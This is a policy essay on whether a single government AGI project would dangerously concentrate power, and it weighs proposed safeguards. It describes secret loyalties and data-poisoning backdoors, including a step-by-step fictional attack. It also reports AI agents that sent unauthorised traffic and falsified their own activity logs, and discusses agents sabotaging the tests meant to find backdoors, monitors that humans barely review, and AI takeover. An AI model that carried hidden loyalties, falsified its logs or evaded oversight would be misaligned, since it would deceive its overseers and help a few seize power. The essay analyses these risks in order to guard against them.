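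## Would one project concentrate power dangerously?

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single project mainly because they expect it to concentrate power. They warn in a note for Forethought that fewer people would have a say in the future, and that at worst a small group could seize permanent control. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled concentration of power "among the most pressing issues in the world", but advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire.

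### What a merger removes

Suppose the director of an AI project quietly has its models trained to favour a political ally. A rival developer would have the skill to discover this and a commercial reason to publicise it. Hadshar and Davidson point out that few people outside a merged project would have both. Academics and auditors might have the skill, but they would need the project's permission to look inside. Rivalry also gives each company a reason to show customers that its AI serves them rather than its developer, and a monopoly would lose that reason.

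The public would also lose access to advanced AI. Competing companies sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, because otherwise rivals would take their customers. A single project would have no rivals to lose customers to, so it could keep its best AI to itself. A newspaper, an opposition party or a state government would then have much weaker AI than the people it was trying to scrutinise.

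However, competition does not guarantee access, since the leading companies already hold back their strongest models. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that companies now acknowledge that the real frontier of AI is in the agents they use internally. Competition mainly limits how long a company can hold a model back.

Third, the project would become more closely tied to the president. Hadshar and Davidson expect AI developers to work closely with the US government however many there are. But the president's time is limited, so the White House can supervise one project far more closely than four companies. The project would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue because it was a separate company. The president might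 be able to dismiss the director of a merged project.

How much difference this makes depends on how concentrated power would be without the project and on how well the project is designed. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a project could have internal checks and could let companies sell its AI. They trust these arrangements less than they trust competition, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals. They also haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

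### When AI replaces people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order or tell the press about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the main risks, and warns that AI-controlled armed forces could make coups more likely. It refers readers to work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group might seize power.

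Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops or exposes it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only 20 people, the chance that nobody does so rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, and whole armies have obeyed terrible orders, but a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer who might refuse.

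AI could also refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A well-trained model might even be more dependable than 1,000 frightened conscripts. However, thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, and whoever controlled the training would decide it. The person giving the illegal order might be able to have the model retrained.

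Replacement has gone furthest inside the AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, use "Handoff" for the process by which a company delegates all its AI research to AI agents. They divide it into three parts:

- **Doing the work.** Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026.
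- **Reviewing it.** Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million.
- **Deciding what to do.** Humans still set the overall direction and approve major steps such as releasing a model. But the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

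Companies expect to complete the process in 2027 or 2028. Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI escaping human control, but the same figures also matter for the risk of a coup. An employee who might have noticed that a model favoured the chief executive or the president now sees almost none of the work.

Government is much further behind. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures show growing dependence on AI rather than the loss of human judgement, since officials who use AI to draft a memo can still refuse to sign it.

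Legal checks may be slow to detect when that changes. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that American standards for due process, delegating authority, giving reasons and judicial review all assume that a human official makes the decision. A court can order an official to explain a decision, but it may learn little if the official only approved what an AI system recommended.

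### Secret loyalties

An AI workforce with a secret loyalty would not alarm people the way one that openly obeyed a single leader would. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call whoever such a model secretly serves its "principal", which could be a hostile state, an AI company executive or another powerful person.

According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues place these models on two scales. One measures how broad a range of conditions activates the loyalty, and the other measures how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A model that writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain password is at the bottom of both scales, and a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal is at the top.

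The simpler kinds are already possible. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with narrow loyalties, and five ways of auditing them from their behaviour alone, such as questioning them. Kwon and colleagues say people can already train models with public weights to have secret loyalties that evade audits of this kind. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal across many situations, but may gain them soon. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This doesn't prove that anyone intended the behaviour, but outsiders would have been much less likely to notice it in a model that only a government project's staff could use.

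Banerjee and Aarne set out a fictional attack, which takes place in late 2028:

1. Chinese intelligence officers trick several engineers at a leading AI company into giving up their login details.
2. They study how the company filters its training data, and work out what kinds of data will get through.
3. They flood public code repositories with this data, and the company trains its next coding model on it.
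4. The model writes normal code for most users, but adds subtle flaws when it recognises American software, such as the naming styles that federal contractors use.
5. Millions of engineers adopt the model. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed software, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to get into financial, industrial and military systems.
6. The company discovers the problem nine months later. By then nobody can tell safe code from compromised code, so the country has to rewrite years of software.

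The attackers in this story are foreign, but an insider could do the same thing more easily. Somebody senior enough could add the data directly and skip the first three steps. They might need very little data, since Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. If the military already relied on the project's models, a disloyal director wouldn't have to break into military systems.

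A single project would make such an attack more damaging, because one model might write nearly everybody's code, with no rival model to check it. Hadshar and Davidson also think a secret loyalty would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project, since fewer independent experts could expose it. The loyalty might then outlast the model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an AI agent working on its own successor could pass on a backdoor or sabotage the tests meant to find it.

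One reasonable reply is that a government project could vet its staff, log every change to a model and require several people to approve each one, which most companies have not done well so far. These measures would hinder a disloyal engineer. They would do less to stop the people who control the logs and approvals, whom critics of a single project fear most.

### The case for a government chain of command

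In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the radical proposal is to leave superintelligence with private chief executives and hope they become benevolent dictators, rather than to have the government run the project. If superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, an executive who controlled it could overthrow the US government. He adds that AI companies' internal controls are so poor that an unvetted employee could go rogue without anyone noticing.

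He then compares the safeguards on the American government with those on AI companies. Elections, courts, constitutional limits and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have restrained the government for more than two centuries. The special governance structures of AI companies, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He adds that the American military could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power but has done neither, and that nobody thinks private companies should have nuclear arsenals to restrain it.

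This is a strong argument, and people who worry about concentrated power accept much of it. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill writes that a private company would by default align its AI to its chief executive or to its own governance system. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board stayed in control, the power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a tiny part of society. Governments at least have some legitimacy, and democracy is the best way yet tried of controlling political power.

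Aschenbrenner's list of proven checks includes generals who refuse illegal orders. But he explains in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president, and generals can't stop an illegal order by refusing it if the president doesn't need them to carry it out.

Other checks depend less on who does the work. Congress could still withhold money, courts could rule against the president, and voters could remove him. These checks would remain useful, but they are slow. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still in court after eight months, while Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to change the situation every week. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their orders, and Congress's control of spending would be a weaker check on a project that could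 earn its own money.

So the record of these institutions is good evidence about the early years of a government project, when it would still depend on thousands of people, but much weaker evidence about the later years. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if a project gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over the rest of the United States. Democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence. A race would make this worse, because the project would have to work fast and in secret, with little time for political oversight.

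Companies also face a restraint that a government doesn't. MacAskill points out that a government starts with far more force than any company, and can monitor a company and take it over if it becomes too powerful. A president who controlled the only AI project would face no higher domestic authority with comparable force. This difference is the best answer to Aschenbrenner's comparison with private nuclear arsenals, because the alternative to one government project could be several companies under a government that runs none of them, rather than several private armies. But the answer works only if the government sees the danger in time. Company executives have less to fear from a government that can't tell what their internal models can do, and Pistillo and colleagues say that companies disclose information about Handoff voluntarily, sporadically and in their own preferred terms.

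### Do several projects really spread power?

The simplest way for several projects to become one is for the leader to get far ahead of the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains how this could happen even if everybody follows the same path. Under ordinary exponential growth, a given lead in time always gives the same proportional advantage. If capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead is always about 1.19 times (2^0.25) as capable as the next one.

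If capability grows faster than exponentially, a leader with a fixed head start gains a growing advantage. Suppose capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left until some date, and the leader is three months ahead. When the follower has 24 months left, the leader has 21 and is 24/21, or about 1.14, times as capable. The leader is twice as capable when the follower has six months left, and four times as capable when the follower has four. Real growth could not follow this curve all the way to that date, because capability would become infinite, but the leader might not need it to last long.

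AI companies seem to expect something like this. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry forecast that once AI helps create the next generation of models, a small head start could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic in 2026 fits the forecast, but METR didn't measure whether Anthropic was pulling away from its competitors.

Several companies could also share power only among themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else hears and believes. Her scenario requires neither a coup nor a single project, because a handful of companies that agreed with one another could bring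 it about.

The American market already has few enough frontier developers to make concentrated power a real concern. The four main developers can watch one another, but they can also reach agreements more easily than forty could. Many people now want them to coordinate on slowing down, which is reasonable, but they could also use the same meetings to pursue goals that don't serve the public.

The third possibility is that one government directs all the companies. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows how much a government can pressure companies without merging them. Having several suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to replace the one that refused. If every supplier accepts the government's terms, having several of them doesn't protect anybody from the government.

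Still, Anthropic kept developing its models after its refusal. According to Dubach, by May the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act to create one unified project. Competing companies therefore still limit the government's power, though less than their number suggests. They probably offer the most protection before AI research speeds up sharply. After that, their protection depends on whether the second-best developer stays close enough to the leader to limit the power of whoever controls it.

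### A de facto world government

Everything so far concerns power within one country. MacAskill thinks the first project to build AGI might become the government of the world without anybody planning it. He assumes that the project can control its AI.

Somebody has to decide what principles the AI follows. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final word, including the power to change those principles. If a large intelligence explosion follows, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, which the board also controls. The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would decide whether to give power back, for example by publishing its models.

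MacAskill calls some of this speculative. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much the project relies on outsiders such as chip suppliers. Competitors might catch up quickly, or practical obstacles might slow everything down. He argues only that the evidence doesn't rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

He thinks a private company's project is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government could take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding chip equipment until they received the model weights. An international project would be harder to restrain, since it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer hostile countries outside.

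Even so, MacAskill prefers a government project to a private one and an international project to a national one. If some project is going to rule the world, he would rather have several democracies control it, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. He also expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies.

MacAskill's note doesn't resolve the tension that the organisations he would most trust with world power are also the ones he thinks most likely to get it. An international project might be the best available world government and still be a mistake, if leaving AI with closely supervised companies meant that no world government arose. He acknowledges that he considers only the implications of taking this scenario seriously, and that other considerations could outweigh them.

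His preference for a coalition of democracies over a worldwide democracy is also open to question, because one of his arguments for it counts multiples rather than people. He argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. But the nine founding countries of his proposed international project have roughly 750 million inhabitants, so more than nine-tenths of humanity would be outside the founding group. He also makes a more convincing practical argument that the United States would be very unlikely to accept a worldwide vote, and that demanding one might lead it to go ahead alone.

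Some people would object to such a project even if its leaders never abused their power, because everybody else would live as they did only with the project's permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a slave with a kind master is still not free. Power might also change the people who held it. Most of us behave decently partly because we need other people's cooperation, and the leaders of a dominant project would no longer need anyone's. A broad coalition would be better than one country, but it would still need its citizens' consent, and an intelligence explosion might leave no time to ask for it.

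Supporters of the race with China want the United States to win so that democracy defeats authoritarianism. Katzke and Futerman argue that if nobody can find effective limits on those who control superintelligence, the best an American victory could offer is "enlightened despotism".

Defenders of a monopoly can answer that the alternatives may be worse. If many groups could build superintelligence, one of them might lose control of it or use it to make catastrophic weapons. A single authority strong enough to prevent this might be worth having despite the objections. The strength of this argument depends on how likely those disasters are.

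### Comparison with loss of control

Researchers who study concentrated power disagree about what it includes. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that some count a takeover by AI as one form of it, while others keep the two apart. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure of power, some worry mainly about the head of an AI company, which gives them a reason to want government control, while others worry mainly about a head of state, which gives them a reason to fear that control.

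Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and concentrated power as three successive barriers a country must get past to win a race. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is. Their argument requires only that each barrier be serious, because a country that avoided war and kept control of its AI could still lose its democracy to concentrated power.

Hadshar and Davidson come closest to ranking the risks of misalignment and concentrated power. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and doubt that this risk outweighs that of concentrated power. But they don't give a probability for a coup or a dictatorship, and they say they haven't modelled the trade-off.

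A rough version is easy to work out. Suppose that merging the companies would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fifth and add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. These numbers are invented:

| Risk of AI catastrophe before merging | Reduction from merging | Added risk of dictatorship | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 5 points | 3 points worse |
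| 25% | 5 points | 5 points | No change |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points better |

Somebody who thought dictatorship only half as bad as losing control of AI would favour the merger at any starting risk above 12.5%. So two people could agree on a merger's effects and still disagree about whether to have one. Hadshar and Davidson also dispute the second column. They don't think centralising would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because it would probably intensify the race with China. If they are right, even a very high risk of catastrophe is no argument for merging.

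The two dangers could also occur together. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and security, and few people would be left who could restrain it. If the AI turned out to have its own goals, the coup would already have removed most of the obstacles to an AI takeover.

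## Safeguards proposed for a single project

The risks of a single project depend partly on the rules that govern it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most detailed set, seven safety features for a project run by the US government. These features draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper doesn't name the experts or give their number, so readers can't tell how widely the experts shared each idea.

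The features deal mainly with accidents, misuse and theft. Hastings-Woodhouse considers concentrated power a serious risk but leaves it outside the paper's scope. This is a large gap, because a rule that gets a warning to the president within minutes helps with dangers from the AI but gives almost no protection against a president who is the danger.

### Warnings and dissent

The people who work directly with a model will usually notice a problem first. Hastings-Woodhouse would require them to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. The thresholds for reporting would be well below the thresholds for stopping work, so leaders would have some warning before they had to stop.

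The model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that the United States set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. The agency delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. An AGI project could copy this system and also let contractors write messages.

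Sending a warning to all recipients at once makes it harder for a manager to suppress it. But the agency could still hold a message back, and every proposed recipient belongs to the project, its board or the executive branch. Adding a few members of Congress would partly fix that.

For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, must review and resolve the complaint. The dissenter can appeal, and can stay anonymous by sending a surrogate. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Congress could instead protect anyone who speaks up in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

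These safeguards all depend on people understanding what they see. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had also falsified their own activity logs. A faster message system wouldn't have helped during those two months because the engineers didn't yet understand what they had seen.

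A warning also achieves little if the recipient can't act on it. California and New York require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. But Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that neither state's law lets the officials who receive the report stop the model.

### Pauses

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by contacting one designated colleague, who would stop it without asking anybody else. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it persuaded them not to stop the run. Whoever called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the auditors and risk monitors, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it.

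The president could also order a halt, but would have to do it through the same colleague, because a data centre cut off from outside networks can't have a remote off switch. If lower levels couldn't resolve the concern, only the board could restart the run.

The project would also have to stop at planned checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the first and largest stage of training
- before post-training, which adapts the model for use
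- before using the model inside the project
- before giving it access to more systems, data or compute.

Before each step, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. The board would have to approve it by a supermajority. Nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. But nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following these rules would probably have to pause, and would reach AGI later.

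Leaders who didn't want to wait could define a pause narrowly. In its safety framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, it couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Perez describes how the company paused the internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls but continued developing Astra in isolated environments. This may have been reasonable, but the leaders of a project racing China would want the same flexibility much more often.

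A hostile employee could use the bottom-up halt for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but prefers the immediate halt because an AI might escape control within hours. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour limits the damage a saboteur could do.

### The board

Congress would create the board. Its members would be civilian technical experts, whom the president would probably nominate and the Senate confirm. The project would need the board's permission to train a model above each new compute threshold, or to use a model for certain kinds of research. The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe, and would have no say in how to use AI against a rival state. This limits the board's power, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two questions are hard to separate, because fear of a rival can affect how much risk people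 will accept.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would need both expert members and the power to make binding rules. The Manhattan Project had a weaker arrangement. Four physicists advised its Interim Committee, set up in 1945, but they weren't full members and the committee could ignore their recommendations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better model. It has up to five experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. But the Energy Department can reject its recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, although the law doesn't require its members to be experts.

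A Supreme Court decision has since made such a board much easier to defeat, because a president could probably fire its members at will. Congress had long allowed presidents to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the court struck down that protection by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The case wasn't about the nuclear bodies, and the court has left the Federal Reserve's independence intact for now. But a board that approved the government's own training runs would exercise executive power at least as plainly as a trade regulator does.

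Limits on how many members may come from one party would then have little effect. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that a president can now remove the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done at the trade commission.

Congress could block that tactic by requiring a share of all seats, including vacant ones, for approval. Suppose approval requires four votes out of five seats. If a president fired two stubborn members, the remaining three would be too few to approve anything. If the law counted only sitting members, the same three could approve every training run. The president could still nominate more compliant experts, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

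### Auditors, intelligence and verification

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary government auditors lack the expertise to examine AI safety work. Inspectors general can demand records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. The one for the AGI project would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked.

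A team separate from the managers would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint, because people who want to go ahead may underestimate the danger. But nobody has a reliable method for making these estimates, so a leader determined to go ahead could probably find an expert whose estimate supported doing so. The board should therefore set the highest acceptable risk before it sees the estimate.

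A geopolitics division would track rivals' progress, mainly China's. It too would be separate from the developers, because they could exaggerate how close China was to justify moving faster. The division would also write plans for crises, including a dangerous discovery that forced the United States to pause, a threat of war, the theft of model weights and an attempted coup inside the project. The response to a coup might be an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say who would order either if the president were one of the plotters.

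The sixth feature is a research programme on verification methods, including controls built into chips. It might be based at Sandia, one of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Foreign scientists could take part, because the work wouldn't expose the project's models. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in 1988, when they jointly tried out seismic methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

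The programme would have no power over the project. It would be useful because a president who could verify a Chinese pause would find it easier to agree to an American one. Leaders who preferred to race could undermine the programme without breaking any rule, by underfunding it.

### Limits on automated research

The seventh feature is a board-approved plan for how far the project may hand its research to AI. It would set how much authority AI systems could have and a hard limit on how much they could speed up the work. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, AI makes research 30 times as fast. People might then need 30 times as many hours to review it, so a project with 100 reviewers would need 3,000.

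A limit on speed is hard to enforce because the speed-up is hard to measure. METR needed 11 weeks of inside access to estimate it at Anthropic. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long the developer took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to complete a review it had defined in advance. The developer would also announce ahead of time which checks must be finished before the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect developers to game both numbers, and a review can take a long time and still be poor. However, an auditor can check dates more easily than a claim about productivity.

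### A project with a narrow job

Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, look for ways to limit a single project's power. One is to have the project do only pre-training and safety testing. Private companies would then adapt its models for particular uses and compete to sell them. With five or more companies in the market, customers could get advanced AI without paying monopoly prices, and only one organisation would be advancing the frontier.

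The law could also forbid the project from earning money, buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. The project's overseers would enforce these bans, and the companies would have a commercial reason to complain if the project withheld its best models from them.

The project would still have the strongest AI in-house. It would need to do some post-training to test a model's dangerous abilities properly, and it would want AI agents for its own research. So it would have finished, capable systems that it had promised to use for only a few purposes. A director could break that promise without anyone outside the project noticing.

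Safety testing also gives the project an excuse to withhold models from the companies. It could declare a model too dangerous to release, perhaps truthfully, and continue to use it internally. A better rule would also bar the project from using such a model in its own research until the board agreed otherwise. Separately, if somebody gave the model a secret loyalty during pre-training, every company's product might inherit it.

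### Selling weights from one step behind

Hadshar and Davidson's weight-selling rule would let other developers buy the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leading project's best model. The project's overseers would enforce the rule, and another sale would follow each time the project trained a new best model.

If growth is steady, rivals would be a year behind if the leader's effective compute grew tenfold in a year, and only a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. But in the faster case, the leader would make as much progress in that month as it once did in a year.

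Real developers train in steps, which makes the lag longer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and each new model uses 30 times as much as the last, models arrive about 18 months apart. When a new one is ready, the project has to sell its predecessor, which is 18 months old. Just before the next one arrives, the newest model that rivals can buy is almost three years old. A project could therefore widen its lead by training fewer, larger models. It could also understate the effective compute of its best model, since outsiders can't easily check how good its algorithms are.

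Even a one-month lead could be dangerous if AI already did most of the work. A project with roughly 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic had at work in August 2026, would get 2,500 years of agent work in a month, from a model that nobody outside could match. The project might use its agents to search for flaws in military software or plan a propaganda campaign. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that exclusive access could also help plotters find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Plotters might not need an army, which they couldn't build in a month. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its own agents were doing, so a one-month lead could end before anyone raised the alarm.

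The rule fits several projects better than one. Hadshar and Davidson proposed it to keep a leader's rivals close behind. If a single project had exclusivity, the buyers could run the old models but couldn't train successors. Buyers would also need enough chips to run the models, and the rule doesn't provide those.

### Why would a powerful project obey?

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that any of these checks would hold once the project had enormous power. If the director started a training run that the board had refused to approve, a court would normally order the director to stop, and the staff or the police would enforce the order. But if AI had replaced most of the staff and the project could defeat the police, there might be nobody able to enforce it.

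Researchers have proposed a hardware safeguard in which chips stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. Perez points out that overseers could then stop the project by not renewing the authorisation, without having to defeat it.

If permission to run the chips must be renewed every 30 days and the director seizes control the day after a renewal, the chips will run for another 29 days. Daily renewal would leave the director much less time, but a single mistake could then shut down every service that used the chips.

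Perez adds that the safeguard depends on who renews the permission and what evidence they require. An agency under the president, the obvious choice, would not protect against the president. Splitting the authority with Congress or allies would be safer. MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights are based on the same idea. The project might still have older chips without the lock, or use its AI to find a way around the lock.

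Another proposed safeguard is to train the models to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic and Microsoft have both published rules under which their models must never resist being shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for a machine, and it protects people against a disobedient AI. But Microsoft's rule also forbids resisting correction, and a model that accepts every correction will accept one from a plotter. It might refuse to help with a coup, then agree after being retrained. Refusal would therefore protect the country only if no small group could retrain the model alone. Otherwise, it would at least force the plotters to take an extra step that others might notice.

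Outside parties could also hold a veto, though their present powers are weak. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything. No American law written for AI lets anyone halt a system that is already running.

When the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Government intervention worked because the government and the developer were separate. In a government project, officials would be giving the order to themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, has the same limitation because it would give the power to order a shutdown to the secretary of homeland security, who serves under the president.

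According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a supervisor with a real veto would need funding that the developer doesn't control, fixed steps for escalating a dispute, and the power to block a few listed actions, including starting a very large training run and letting AI agents work outside a closed environment. The developer couldn't dismiss the person who held that power. Bank supervision works this way, though not perfectly. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

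A supervisor also needs a practical way to enforce a stop. Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt an AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and stopping it at one may leave it running elsewhere. A project that owned all six could ignore an outsider's order. The supervisor's veto is much stronger if other organisations own the data centres or supply the electricity, and have a legal duty to cut the project off.

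The remaining answer is to set the rules early, while the project still needs other people's money, chips and labour. Stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so nobody has to decide in a panic. For government programmes, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach conditions to the budget. Congress could go further and make the project's funding and legal authority expire every year unless it voted to renew them. A president would then need new votes to continue the project, which is a stronger check than a law that stays in force until Congress repeals it. This check would work only if the project couldn't support itself, which is another reason to stop it from selling its own AI.

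Early rules can still be lost, as when a single court decision ended the protection that trade commissioners had had since 1914. Rules built into chips or data centres are harder to reverse quickly, because the hardware has to be replaced or rebuilt, but they also take longer to create. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that a convincing prototype of a chip with built-in controls would take about 18 months of concerted work. If that work started now, the prototype would be ready in mid-2028, after the point in 2027 when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers. A project that began today would therefore spend at least its first year and a half under rules that its leaders could choose to break.
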